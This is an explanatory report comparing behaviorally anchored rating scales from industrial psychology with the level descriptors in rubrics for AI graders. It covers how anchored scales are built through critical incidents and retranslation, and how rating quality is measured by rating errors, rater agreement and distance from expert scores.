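# Behaviorally anchored rating scales and level-by-level scoring descriptions in AI grading rubrics

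## What anchored scales are and how AI graders came to use them

A behaviorally anchored rating scale, or BARS, is a scale for rating how well a person does a job, with concrete examples of behavior to show what each point means. Industrial psychologists introduced the format in 1963, hoping to make supervisors' ratings of their staff less subjective.

Similar scales are now used to test language models. Having people score free-form answers is slow and expensive, so developers give much of the work to AI graders, which are language models prompted or trained to score the output of another model or a person. Research papers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The grader receives the text along with a rubric, which contains the written criteria and scoring rules. Many rubrics describe what earns each score from 1 to 5.

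Psychologists compared anchored scales with simpler ones for about two decades after 1963, and often found no advantage to the anchored scales. How much these findings apply to AI rubrics depends on how similar the rubrics are to anchored scales, and how similar AI graders are to human raters.

### One dimension in three forms

Both kinds of scale divide performance into aspects called dimensions, such as rapport or clarity, each with its own scale. AI rubrics usually call a dimension a criterion. The table below shows one dimension, "builds rapport", for a person who answers calls on a bank's helpline. The plain scale's labels come from a textbook chapter, *Performance Appraisal Part 1*. The anchors and descriptors are fictional.

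| Score | Plain scale | BARS, with behavioral anchors | AI rubric, with level descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | Heard that a caller's husband had died, stopped the security questions and offered to ring back another day | Responds to the caller's feelings and circumstances throughout, and adapts the call to them |
| 4 | Very good | Picked up a caller's remark about moving house and asked how the move had gone | Is warm and attentive, with an occasional missed cue |
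| 3 | Good | Said good morning, took the account number and fixed the problem without further talk | Is polite but impersonal; acknowledges the caller's situation only briefly |
| 2 | Fair | Typed through a caller's explanation, then asked for all of it again | Shows little interest in the caller and misses most cues |
| 1 | Poor | Told a caller in tears that other people were waiting | Is cold, dismissive or hostile |

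A plain scale, which psychologists call a graphic rating scale, has numbers or single words and no behavioral examples. The textbook chapter criticizes it as vague because it is unclear what "good communication skills" are, or whether they are the same for a salesperson and a software developer.

The other two columns try to fix this in different ways. A behavioral anchor describes one thing that somebody did, while a level descriptor is a general statement about any performance that belongs at that level. If the helpline worker never had a bereaved caller, the anchor at 5 describes an event that did not happen, and the rater has to judge from everything else they have seen whether this worker would have done that sort of thing. Early papers therefore use the term "behavioral expectation scale". A descriptor avoids the problem because it names no particular event, but it leaves more room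 for interpretation. Two raters could agree on every fact of a call and still disagree about whether the worker missed "most" cues or "an occasional" one.

So evidence about anchors may not apply to descriptors, or vice versa. A vivid anchor can lead raters to look for that exact incident and overlook the rest, but a rubric made only of descriptors doesn't have this problem because it contains no incidents. Likewise, a model's trouble interpreting words like "mostly" is not a reason to avoid concrete examples.

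The AI literature does not distinguish between anchors and descriptors. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader score how assertive a simulated person's answers were, using what they call a behavioral anchor for each score level. The one for level 3 begins "States their view but then leaves it to others". In this report's terms, that is a descriptor, because it summarizes a pattern rather than reporting a single act.

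A rubric can also combine descriptors and anchors. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during operations. Its rubric gives a descriptor and sample remarks at levels 1, 3 and 5 of each dimension. For "actionability", the descriptor for a 5 is "Highly precise, step-by-step action that is immediately executable", and one of the samples, which is close to a true anchor, is "Move your needle holder 2 cm forward."

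Kocielnik and colleagues call the result a BARS, but they built it differently from the way psychologists do. GPT-4o proposed the dimensions and wrote the first anchors, and the researchers later added real remarks on which two human raters agreed with each other but not with the model. One remark, "Ok, open that up", is an example of level 3 for both actionability and clarity. The psychologists' procedure includes a check called retranslation, in which new judges sort the examples back into dimensions. A remark that fits two dimensions equally well would probably fail this check.

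### From the graphic scale to the grading prompt

The plain scale is about a century old. In *The Historical Roots of Visual Analog Scale in Psychology*, Shiina (2021) traces it to the Scott Company, psychologist Walter Dill Scott's firm, and treats it as the firm's joint work. Scott published one in a popular magazine in November 1920, two colleagues presented the method at a conference the next month, and books followed in 1921 and 1923.

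Some of these early scales included verbal descriptions decades before anyone proposed a BARS. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, describes a straight line with short descriptive phrases beneath it to guide the rater, who could mark any point on the line. It also describes an older form in which each phrase had a number, like a short level descriptor. For example, "slightly reserved" was a 2.

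Meanwhile, researchers were cataloguing rating errors. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, count Edward Thorndike's 1920 work on halo among the first landmarks. Halo is a rater's tendency to let one general impression influence the scores on every dimension, as when a supervisor who likes a helpline worker gives high marks for rapport, accuracy and punctuality alike. Leniency is a tendency to score everyone too high. The word "lenient" seems to go back to a 1929 paper, where it meant rating "well above the midpoint of the scales used". That is slightly different from scoring too high, since well-chosen staff may deserve scores above the midpoint.

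According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of research on appraisal, decades of work on graphic scales found the ratings unreliable, lenient and bunched into a narrow range. Many scholars blamed the forms, which gave raters little guidance about what the points meant. In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed anchoring the scales with critical incidents, which are short reports of something a person did that was notably effective or ineffective. They set out a procedure for choosing the incidents and placing them on the scale. The finished scales usually have five to nine points.

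The enthusiasm faded. In 1980 Landy and Farr reviewed the research, found no format clearly better than the others and, as *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* recounts, called for a moratorium on studies of rating formats. Researchers turned to how raters take in and process information about the people they judge. They heeded the call widely enough that Gorman and Meriac (2015) could title a conference symposium *It's Okay to Do Rating Format Research Again*.

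Written levels came back into use with AI graders, and researchers arrived at them in more than one way. Kocielnik and colleagues took the format directly from industrial psychology and cite reviews of BARS from 1975 and 1980. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *The BIGGEN BENCH*, objected that most tests of free-form answers scored them for something broad, such as "helpfulness", when people disagree about what is helpful. They gave each of the 765 test items in their benchmark, usually written BiGGen-Bench, its own rubric, an idea they credit to research on interviewing. For a math problem, for instance, a grader might check whether the working substitutes the variables logically instead of judging how helpful it is overall.

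Graded levels are common in AI grading but not universal. *RubriX* (2026) introduces a fast rubric-based grader and tests it on six human-labelled benchmarks. Among these, BiGGen-Bench and a collection of learner essays use five levels. HealthBench, which has physicians' judgments on health conversations, uses criteria that an answer either meets or fails. A news-summary benchmark uses a plain 1 to 5 scale with no level descriptions.

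### The BiGGen-Bench template

The prompt that goes to the grader in BiGGen-Bench comes from Prometheus, an earlier project on language models as evaluators. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, print the version they used. Its parts come in this order:

| Part of the prompt | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Task description | Orders to write feedback based strictly on the rubric, then give a whole number from 1 to 5 |
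| Instruction | The task that the model under test had to do |
| Response | That model's answer |
| Reference answer | A sample answer worth a 5 |
| Evaluation axis | The quality in question, in other words the dimension |
| Score descriptions | Five lines, one for each score from 1 to 5 |

The five score descriptions are level descriptors. The reference answer is a single concrete performance with a score attached, so it is very nearly a behavioral anchor for the top of the scale. The template therefore combines the two devices. Deleting the score descriptions but keeping the reference answer does not produce a plain scale, because one anchor remains.

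The layout remains in use. The appendix to *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) has a BiGGen-Bench prompt with the same parts and more direct instructions. It includes the line "Match the response to the score description (1-5) it best fits", and it presents the reference answer as an example to calibrate the top of the scale, so that a valid answer in different words isn't marked down. To guard against leniency, the grader may give a 5 only when the response clearly matches the top description and has no notable flaw, a rule much like one a personnel department might write for its managers.

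### The promise, and who has to keep it

Both traditions rest on the expectation that raters who share a picture of each level will agree more and judge better. The National Research Council describes anchors as a way to align raters' ideas of good and poor performance. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly argue that when a rubric defines a concept loosely, a model relies on whatever version of the concept it learned in training, and that anchors reduce this reliance.

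This expectation involves both interrater reliability, which is agreement between different raters of the same performance, and accuracy, which is how close ratings come to the scores of experts who have studied that performance. Raters can agree without being accurate. If they share a mistaken idea of what a 5 looks like, they will give similar scores that differ from the experts' scores.

Both also depend on who is rating. As the National Research Council puts it, "The scale does not measure performance; people measure performance using scales." In AI grading, the rater is a model, whose situation differs from a supervisor's in several ways that affect how far the older results apply.

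Memory is the most obvious difference between a supervisor and an AI grader. A supervisor filling in an annual appraisal looks back over months of work. Research reviewed by the National Research Council suggests that supervisors turn what they see into judgments of character ("mature", "hard-working") and remember those. When they fill in a form about specific behaviors, they may be reconstructing the behavior from the judgment. An anchor that describes a precise act is not much help to a rater who no longer remembers the acts. An AI grader has the whole text available, so in this respect written levels have a better chance of working for it than for a typical supervisor.

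The supervisor also has to summarize many performances, good and bad, in one number, while the grader usually scores a single response. But the grader often lacks the supervisor's knowledge of the circumstances. In the surgical study, the model read one transcribed remark at a time, about eight words long on average, with no earlier dialogue and no video. One of the six dimensions was timeliness, meaning whether the remark came during the action or after it, which is seldom clear from eight words. Two human raters agreed less on timeliness than on anything else in the rubric.

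Raters' motives can also distort scores. A supervisor has to go on working with the person being rated and may know that a raise depends on the score, and rewording the form doesn't remove these reasons to be generous. By 1991 some researchers had concluded that this kind of workplace context affects ratings so strongly that precise measurement was an impractical goal. An AI grader has no working relationship to protect, so part of what made the older scales fail may be absent. But it has distortions of its own, and Kocielnik and colleagues cite evidence that extra detail in a prompt corrects only a fraction of the errors that come from a model's prior notion of a concept.

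Agreement also means something different when it is between two runs of one model, which are nearly the same rater twice, rather than between two supervisors with separate histories. The surgical study measured agreement with weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and which counts wide disagreements much more heavily than narrow ones. Two runs of GPT-4o, on a setting that removes most randomness, scored between 0.92 and 1.00 depending on the dimension, while the two human raters scored between 0.44 and 0.79 on 30 remarks. The high figures show that GPT-4o is repeatable, which is a weaker property than interrater reliability. Agreement between different models is a better comparison with the human figures. When two other models applied the same rubric to the full set of remarks, their average agreement with GPT-4o was 0.53 and 0.60, no better than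 the agreement between the human raters.

Supervisors can also compare the people they rate with one another and apply what they learn in training to every later rating. In the surgical study, each remark went to the model in a separate request so that no score could influence the next. Each prompt therefore had to include all the information about the levels that the model was meant to use.

Finally, an employer builds a BARS for a job and may use it for years on everyone who holds that job, but a BiGGen-Bench rubric applies to only one test item, so its descriptors can be far more specific than those on an appraisal form.

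Some human rating is much closer to AI grading than annual appraisals are. The learner essays among the *RubriX* benchmarks were scored by two trained raters who did not supervise the writers, on five levels for overall proficiency and for each of six traits. Results from raters like these deserve more weight as a precedent for AI grading than results from supervisors.

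## Building an anchored scale from observed behavior

Smith and Kendall wanted the people who know a job, not the psychologist studying it, to decide what goes on its rating scale. Their procedure passes the material through several groups of these experts, and each group checks what the one before it produced. Carretta and Walters (1991), in *The Development of Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales (BARS) for Evaluating USAFA Pilot*, followed it to build scales on which US Air Force instructors could rate their students. They list the steps roughly as follows:

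1. One group names the dimensions of the job and defines good, average and poor performance on each.
2. A second group gives examples of good, average and poor behavior for every dimension.
3. A third group receives the examples in random order and puts each one under the dimension it represents best.
4. A fourth group rates how effective the behavior in each example is.
5. The researcher computes the mean and standard deviation of each example's ratings, then picks anchors that have small standard deviations and that together cover the scale from poor to good.

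The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their mean, so a small one means the judges largely agreed. Each anchor goes on the scale at its mean rating, which does not have to be a whole number.

In practice the groups often overlap. Carretta and Walters had the same 22 instructors do both the sorting and the rating. Finley (1975), in *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity upon the Psychometric*, built scales for store managers at a department store chain, and the supervisors who helped develop the scales later used them.

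### Collecting the incidents

The examples on an anchored scale are usually critical incidents. In 1954, the psychologist John Flanagan described a technique for collecting them. People who have watched others do the job report exceptionally good and poor behavior in its most important parts. According to the National Research Council, a report usually gives the circumstances and what the person did, and sometimes the result. Flanagan and his colleagues used the technique to study air traffic controllers, foremen and research scientists. They also collected and analyzed more than 3,000 incidents for military officers.

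Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994) held seven four-hour workshops with 93 supervisors for a US Army project, described in *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors*. The workshop leader showed the supervisors three badly written incidents and how to fix them, and told them to concentrate on what the person actually did. The supervisors then wrote for about two and a half hours and produced 841 incidents, an average of nine each. The researchers cut these to 600 because some were illegible or too fragmentary, some involved several aspects of the job at once, and some were so alike that they may have described the same supervisor.

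Sadacca and colleagues took their dimensions from the incidents. Three psychologists independently sorted roughly the first 350 incidents into categories they devised themselves, compared results, and repeated this with two more batches until they had settled on 12 categories. Carretta and Walters started with eight personality traits that experienced fighter pilots from Canada, Norway and the United States had picked as important for flying fighters. Instructors then had to think of student behavior that showed each trait. Starting with traits is riskier because two traits with different names may show up in the same behavior.

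The National Research Council reports that measurement experts have two main reservations about critical incidents, which are that the wording can be imprecise and that the collection can miss important behavior. Routine competent work, for example, seldom seems worth writing down. In the Army project, four of the 12 categories accounted for more than half of the incidents that judges could place reliably. Sadacca and colleagues suggest treating these counts as a sign of how critical each category is, but add that the counts may only reflect how easy the behavior is to observe.

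### Sorting them back into dimensions

Retranslation is named after a check on translated texts, in which a second translator turns the text back into the original language to see whether the translation kept its meaning. In building a scale, one group writes examples of behavior for each dimension, and fresh judges then match each example to a dimension. If they choose a different dimension from the one the example was written for, either the example is poor or the dimension is not distinct from its neighbors.

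Researchers have set the pass mark at very different heights.

| Study | Judges who must agree on the dimension | Limit on the spread of effectiveness ratings | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadacca and colleagues | 50% | Standard deviation of 1.333 or less on a 9-point scale | 325 of 600 incidents |
| Carretta and Walters | 68% (15 of 22) | "Relatively small", on a 4-point scale | 37 of 73 examples passed the sorting; 4 of 8 dimensions remained |
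| Finley | 80% | "Comparatively small", on a 7-point scale | 11 of 18 dimensions |

The Army's 50% cutoff is stricter than it looks, because judges sorting at random among 12 categories would put only about 8% of their choices in any one of them. Still, it can admit an incident that half the judges placed elsewhere. The limit on spread has a clearer rationale. Each incident went to at least 16 judges, and with 16 judges a standard deviation of 1.333 gives the mean a standard error of a third of a point, which Sadacca and colleagues considered stable enough. On average, a judge agreed with the majority's placement 84% of the time, and the researchers removed two judges who agreed only 53% and 56% of the time.

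Smith and Kendall's own rule was stricter in another respect, because it required judges both to agree clearly and to choose the dimension the example was written for. Carretta and Walters applied a later, looser rule that requires only the agreement. Judges assigned 11 of the 37 examples that passed to a different dimension from the one the writers intended, so the original rule would have kept at most 26.

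Carretta and Walters dropped aggressiveness, decisiveness, leadership and risk taking because instructors could not tell them apart. A student who isn't afraid to decide on incomplete information might be showing any of these four traits, or assertiveness. The traits overlapped from the start, since a "take charge" attitude appears among the examples for aggressiveness, assertiveness and leadership. Without the sorting step, the Air Force would have had eight scales, several of them probably measuring much the same thing.

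### A worked example

Suppose a bank is building a rapport scale for its telephone helpline. The incidents and figures here are invented. Twenty judges sort each incident into a dimension and rate its effectiveness from 1 to 7. The bank keeps an incident if at least 70% of the judges choose the same dimension and the standard deviation of their ratings is no more than 1.3.

| Incident | Judges choosing the same dimension | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Result |
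|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. When a caller mentioned a recent operation, asked how the recovery was going before turning to the overdraft | 17 (85%) | 5.9 | 0.8 | Kept, and placed at 5.9 |
| B. Took a worried caller step by step through how the bank would refund a stolen payment | 11 (55%) | Not needed | Not needed | Dropped |
| C. Chatted for ten minutes with a lonely caller while other people waited | 18 (90%) | 4.1 | 2.1 | Dropped |

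Eleven judges put incident B under rapport, because the worker calmed the caller down, and the other nine put it under clarity. A supervisor who had seen something similar would not know which scale to rate it on. The incident would still have met the Army's cut-off and gone on to the second test.

Incident C passes the sorting easily, but it is a poor anchor for the middle of the scale even though its mean rating is 4.1. About half of the judges gave it a 6 or 7 for kindness, most of the others gave it a 2 because of the people left waiting, and none thought it was average. If it were printed beside the 4, some supervisors would conclude that a 4 is generous and others that it is harsh.

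### Why good middle anchors are hard to find

A mean near the end of a scale can only come from agreement, but a mean in the middle can also come from judges who disagree in opposite directions, as with incident C. On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest standard deviation that an incident with mean *m* can have is the square root of (7 − *m*)(*m* − 1). For a mean of 6.8 that is about 1.1, so the incident would pass the bank's limit of 1.3 whatever the individual ratings were. For a mean of 4.1 it is about 3.0, so the incident's standard deviation can far exceed the limit.

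Middle incidents are also scarce before any judge sees them, because the technique asks for behavior that was notably effective or ineffective.

The Army data had very few middle-level incidents. Of the 325 incidents that passed both tests, 57% were at the high level, about 40% were at the low level, and less than 3% were in the middle, which is fewer than ten incidents for the whole set of scales. Sadacca and colleagues had to write most of the middle descriptions themselves, as statements falling between the high and low ones.

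These counts cover only incidents that had already passed the limit on spread, so they cannot be used to separate the two causes. Judges certainly disagreed often about the worth of some kinds of incident. They agreed that 19 incidents belonged under "resolving employee conflicts", but only nine of those passed the limit on spread. Supervisors often disagree about whether a manager who steps into a quarrel has helped.

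Finley's results are more encouraging. The supervisors had to supply moderate examples as well as extreme ones, and each of the 11 surviving dimensions had a usable middle anchor. The judges disagreed no more about these anchors than about the others. The standard deviations of their ratings average about 0.7 for the middle anchors, 0.9 for the high ones and 0.8 for the low ones, and every judge rated the middle anchor for "sales" exactly 4. But Finley had selected anchors for small standard deviations and excluded dimensions without suitable anchors spread along the scale. Good middle anchors evidently exist if people look for them, but these results don't show how many candidates it takes to find one.

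Finley points out that a specific act of moderate merit may also fit an outstanding employee, so an anchor can mislead raters even when all the judges place it in the middle of the scale. The middle anchor for "rewarding and motivating employees" has the manager sometimes telling staff at closing time that they have accomplished a lot today, and the best manager in the chain might well do the same. Finley also wrote a general statement for each level, and the middle one avoids this problem because it describes a manager who "may not always" praise exceptional work but sometimes does. Someone is often average because of how regularly they do something, which a single incident can't show. A level descriptor can, which gives it an advantage over a behavioral anchor in the middle of the scale.

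It is also unclear how many points need an anchor. Finley anchored three points on a 7-point scale, and Iseral (2020), in *Does Defining More Anchors on Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales Increase Rater Accuracy*, found little earlier research on the question.

### Observing first, rating later

Smith and Kendall intended raters using the finished scale to note behavior as it happened, compare each note with the anchors to decide how high on the scale it belonged, and only later give an overall rating. They did not intend raters to fill it in once a year from memory.

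At the bank, a supervisor might write in March that a worker remembered a regular caller's name and asked after her son. This seems a little less impressive than incident A, at 5.9, so the supervisor enters it at about 5. By December there are a dozen such entries, most between 4 and 5, with one bad day at 2. The supervisor bases the rating on the whole pattern and can show the entries behind it.

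The last step is a prediction, so Smith and Kendall recommended wording anchors as things the person "could be expected to" do. One of Carretta and Walters's anchors describes a student who could be expected to make excuses for his or her performance. An instructor can choose that anchor without having heard the student make an excuse.

Carretta and Walters kept part of the record-keeping by requiring the instructor to support each rating with a specific example of the student's behavior. They also grouped the anchors into three broad bands (more than adequate, adequate and less than adequate), because raters sometimes object to the order of anchors on a scale. Such objections can be reasonable. In Finley's dimension "effective use of employees", the high anchor has a mean of 5.36 (standard deviation 0.80) and the middle anchor has a mean of 4.54 (standard deviation 0.93), so some judges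 probably saw little difference between them.

Notes made at the time counter the fading memory that makes annual appraisals unreliable, but according to some psychologists, later studies of the format mostly tested the printed scale without them. An AI grader scoring a single response has nothing to predict, so the "could be expected to" wording serves no purpose. It would make sense for a grader that had to judge a model from a sample of its conversations, as a supervisor judges a worker from a sample of calls. Prompts like BiGGen-Bench's instruct the grader to write feedback before giving a score, which is the closest current practice comes to such notes, although the grader writes that feedback with the whole scale already in view.

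### What it costs, and what the raters get out of it

Sadacca and colleagues give enough detail to estimate roughly how much time supervisors spent building the scales. The 93 supervisors who wrote incidents and the 66 who sorted them each spent four hours in a workshop, for a total of about 640 hours. Most judges had 160 incidents to sort, and the researchers had allowed between a minute and a minute and a half for each. The project ended with 13 scales, so each took nearly 50 hours of supervisors' time on average. This excludes the time psychologists spent running the workshops, devising the categories and writing the scales.

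Delays in building an anchored scale can matter as much as the hours of work it takes. Finley's retranslation took so long that the anchored scales weren't ready for the first round of ratings, and the supervisors had to start with other forms.

Incidents can be collected more cheaply online. In *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview*, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) wrote 12 interview questions to assess four social skills and put them to 68 people on a crowdsourcing platform, asking for answers in the form of critical incidents. The answers were good enough to build scales from. This method suits interviews particularly well because it collects the same kind of material that interviewers will rate, which is answers to questions. It would work less well for the helpline, where people with no experience of the job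 would have to imagine what its workers do.

AI grading resembles the interview in this respect. The behavior to be rated is a written response, and a developer can generate thousands of them by running a few models on the same task. Collecting material, which took the Army seven workshops, therefore takes little effort, but human judgments about that material still take substantial work.

Advocates of the procedure argue that some of the effort it takes brings later benefits, because the people who will do the rating take part. Carretta and Walters give the usual reasons: the scale uses language its users understand, raters may take more care with a scale they helped to design, and the people they rate may be more willing to accept the result. Finley adds that sorting incidents helps train raters, because it makes them think about what separates one dimension or level from another. Finley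 also cites a 1971 study in which untrained raters had relatively little success with scales of this type.

If Finley is right, some of the benefit comes from building the scale rather than from its format, and an organization that borrows a finished scale would miss that part. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974) describes a trial in two large hospitals, where pairs of supervisors rated nurses on a borrowed scale of Smith and Kendall's type and on a simpler numbered one. Interrater reliability and the supervisors' confidence in their ratings were both slightly higher with the borrowed scale. This suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on participation, but the trial can't show how much participation would have added because no group built its own scale.

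An AI grader does not get this benefit in the same way, because it receives only the finished text. Writing the rubric may still help its author understand the task better.

### How AI rubrics are usually written

A typical AI rubric comes from one author, or from a language model in a single pass. The author chooses the criteria, describes each score from 5 down to 1, and starts grading. Even the surgical-feedback rubric, which was developed more carefully than most, did not have fresh judges sort and rate its examples.

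In 1975, Finley wrote the general statements mentioned above in much the same way, taking the definition of each dimension and adding positive modifiers for the high level, negative ones for the low level and a mixture for the middle. Finley placed the three statements at 6, 4 and 2 on a 7-point scale and calls these positions arbitrary. Many AI rubrics read as though they were written this way, with a response described as "fully" clear at the top, "somewhat" clear in the middle and "not" clear at the bottom.

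If a rubric is written without first collecting examples, its levels may not match the responses that models produce. The description for a 1 may fit no response, while most responses fall between the descriptions for 3 and 4.

It also skips the effectiveness ratings. The author assumes that the description beside the 4 describes work worth a 4, and that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Finley's figures show how wrong such assumptions can be. For "rewarding and motivating employees", the specific high-level anchor describes a manager telling an employee that she did a job better than the manager could have. The judges' mean rating for it was 4.8, only one point above the middle anchor, though an author might well have put it at 6.

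The most serious omission is probably retranslation. Without it, a rubric with separate criteria for "clarity", "coherence" and "organization" may score one quality three times, just as the Air Force's list included one kind of boldness under several names. Adding up the three scores would then triple that quality's weight, even though nobody had decided it should count that much.

The time required is a fair excuse for some of this. BiGGen-Bench has 765 rubrics. At the Army's rate of nearly 50 hours a scale, they would have taken more than 37,000 hours, or about 18 years of one person's full-time work. No one would spend that long on rubrics that each apply to a single test item. A rubric that a company uses to grade every answer its model gives is much closer to an appraisal form, and a few days of sorting and rating would be a small effort.

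The sorting doesn't require behavioral anchors either. In the Army project, Sadacca and colleagues compared the incidents kept after sorting with the descriptions they had already drafted for each level, and revised the descriptions until they covered the content of those incidents. This gave the descriptions supporting evidence, at least at the top and bottom levels. An AI developer could do the same with real responses, or could remove the labels from a finished rubric, shuffle the descriptions and ask a few colleagues which criterion and score each belongs to.

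The colleagues might report that two of the criteria are indistinguishable, in which case the author would have to merge them or drop one. An author who writes a rubric in one pass skips this check and keeps every criterion they thought of. Carretta and Walters lost half of their dimensions this way and Finley lost seven of 18, although experts who knew the work well had thought the dimensions worth rating.

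## Choosing what counts as a better rating

A carefully built scale is worth the effort only if it produces better ratings, but most workplaces have no correct ratings against which to check a supervisor's. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists instead looked for signs of bad rating, such as scores that were nearly all high, and preferred whichever scale showed fewer of them. Many comparisons of anchored and plain scales relied on this method.

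### Rating errors

The symptoms of poor rating, usually called rating errors, are leniency, halo and a narrow range of scores. All three are easy to calculate from the ratings alone. If the average on a 7-point scale is 5.5, above the midpoint of 4, the raters look lenient. If scores for rapport and clarity nearly always rise and fall together, the pattern looks like halo. If almost everyone gets a 4 or a 5, the raters seem unable or unwilling to tell people apart.

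These conclusions depend on how well people really performed, which nobody knows. Saal and colleagues give the example of weight lifters rated for strength, whose high average would not be the raters' fault. Likewise, helpline workers who build rapport well may also explain things more clearly, and a well-run team may have few bad performers. The error measures assume that true performance centers on the midpoint, spreads widely and varies independently from one dimension to the next.

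Researchers didn't agree on how to define or measure rating errors. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles published between 1975 and 1977 and found four ways of calculating halo, three of calculating leniency and five of calculating interrater reliability. Leniency could still mean either scoring too high or scoring above the midpoint. Researchers also sometimes used the same statistic for different purposes. Some counted it as halo when particular raters favored particular people, while others took the absence of that pattern as a sign that raters agreed.

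Which scale came out better could depend on the definition chosen. Saal and colleagues describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on a plain scale and on a mixed standard scale, where the rater judges whether a person is better than, equal to or worse than each of several shuffled descriptions. Of 16 calculations, nine favored the plain scale, five favored the mixed standard scale and two showed no difference. The mixed standard scale's average rating was closer to the midpoint, which counted in its favor when the average was used to measure leniency and against it when the average was used to measure central tendency (the habit of avoiding extreme scores).

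Rating errors are barely correlated with inaccuracy, so they are of little use for judging which ratings are better. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) pooled ten studies with a combined sample of 1,096 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of error and measures of accuracy. The 90th percentile of the correlations was 0.11. A laboratory study, *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, found that the relationship between error and accuracy depended partly on "true halo", the extent to which a person's real performance on different dimensions is correlated.

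Critics and defenders of performance ratings agree on few points, but one is that error measures are poor evidence of rating quality. Psychologists who want employers to abandon ratings argue that these measures rest on arbitrary assumptions about how performance is distributed. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), who defend redesigning scales in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, conclude that the research said to have debunked better scales is dubious because it mostly counted errors. By the same reasoning, a study that favored anchored scales because they reduced leniency is no more convincing.

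### Agreement between raters

Researchers can measure interrater reliability whenever two or more raters judge the same performance, without guessing how performance is distributed. They often report the correlation between pairs of raters, or an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects differences between the people rated. If one supervisor always gives a point more than another, the correlation between their ratings is 1. Some versions of the intraclass correlation count that gap as disagreement, and others ignore it.

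When there is no objective record of performance, agreement between raters may be the best evidence available, even though raters can agree without being accurate. Saal and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which training raters to avoid halo also lowered their agreement, as we would expect if some of that agreement had come from a shared general impression.

### Distance from expert scores

Measuring accuracy directly requires performances that somebody has already scored with great care. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, videotaped people performing two jobs and had 14 expert judges rate the performances. The experts agreed almost completely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.97, so Borman used their average ratings as "true scores" to measure how accurately 146 college students rated the same tapes.

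In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, Pulakos (1984) used Borman's tapes of managers talking with a problem employee and calculated accuracy in two ways for each dimension. In the formulas below, *x* is a rating, *t* is the matching true score and *n* is the number of people rated.

Distance from true scores is the average size of the gap between the two, so lower is better:

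distance = Σ|*x* − *t*| / *n*

Differential accuracy is the correlation between ratings and true scores across the people rated, so higher is better:

*r* = Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)(*t* − mean of *t*) / √[Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)² × Σ(*t* − mean of *t*)²]

Suppose two supervisors at the bank rate the same four workers for rapport on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ann | Ben | Cora | Dev | Correlation | Mean distance |
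|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Rater A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Rater B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Rater A gives everyone one point too many, which doesn't affect the correlation. Rater B is right about Ben and Cora and one point off for Ann and Dev, so the mean distance is 2/4, or 0.5. B's ratings and the true scores both average 4. B's deviations from that average are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the true deviations are −2, −1, 1 and 2, which gives a correlation of 6/√(4 × 10), or 0.95.

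A is the better rater by correlation, and B is better by distance. If the bank wants to promote one worker, it should ask A, who rates Dev highest, because B has Cora and Dev tied. If the bank requires extra training for anyone who scores below 4, it should ask B, because A would excuse Ben. A's mistake is also easier to fix. Once the bank knows that A rates everyone a point too high, it can subtract a point from each rating to make A's ratings correct, but no adjustment to B's ratings can separate Ann from Ben, because B gave them the same rating.

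In 1955, the psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed dividing inaccuracy into four parts, two of which describe these raters. All of A's error is in elevation, the overall average, and all of B's is in differential elevation, how far apart the rater places people. The other two parts apply only when people are rated on several dimensions. One is error about which dimensions the whole group is strong or weak on, and the other is error about each person's own strengths and weaknesses. Cronbach's name for the last part, "differential accuracy", is also used for the correlation, so Hoffman and colleagues call the correlation "Borman's differential accuracy".

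The measures rarely diverge as much for real raters as they do for A and B. Among Pulakos's raters, distance and differential accuracy correlated at −0.82 on a BARS and −0.77 on a behavioral observation scale (BOS), on which the rater reports how often each listed behavior occurred. The correlations are negative because a good rater has a low distance and a high differential accuracy. Pulakos preferred distance because the aim was to find out whether raters could match a performance to the right point on the scale. Level descriptors are also meant to help graders find the right point, so a correlation alone is a weak test of them. A rubric could lead a grader to give a 4 to every answer that fits the description of a 3, and a 5 to every answer that fits the description of a 4, without lowering the correlation.

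This method is mostly confined to the laboratory because expert scores take so much work to produce. Pulakos gave ten experts scripts of the tapes to study before they produced true scores for the observation scale, and no employer could do the same for a year of ordinary work.

### Telling dimensions apart

Hoffman and colleagues wanted a measure that would work outside the laboratory. They collected ratings of managers on seven dimensions from each manager's supervisor and subordinates, then used a statistical model to divide the variation in ratings into parts due to the dimensions, who was rating, and error. If a supervisor and the subordinates both consider a manager better at solving problems than at handling stress, that shared pattern counts toward the dimensions. Random differences between dimension scores count as error, so raters can't do well just by varying their scores.

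Separation between dimensions matters most when the ratings are meant as feedback. Hoffman and colleagues cite an earlier study of two popular rating forms in which dimensions accounted for only 7% of the variation on average. A manager who received a separate score for each skill on such a form would mostly be seeing the raters' general impressions repeated.

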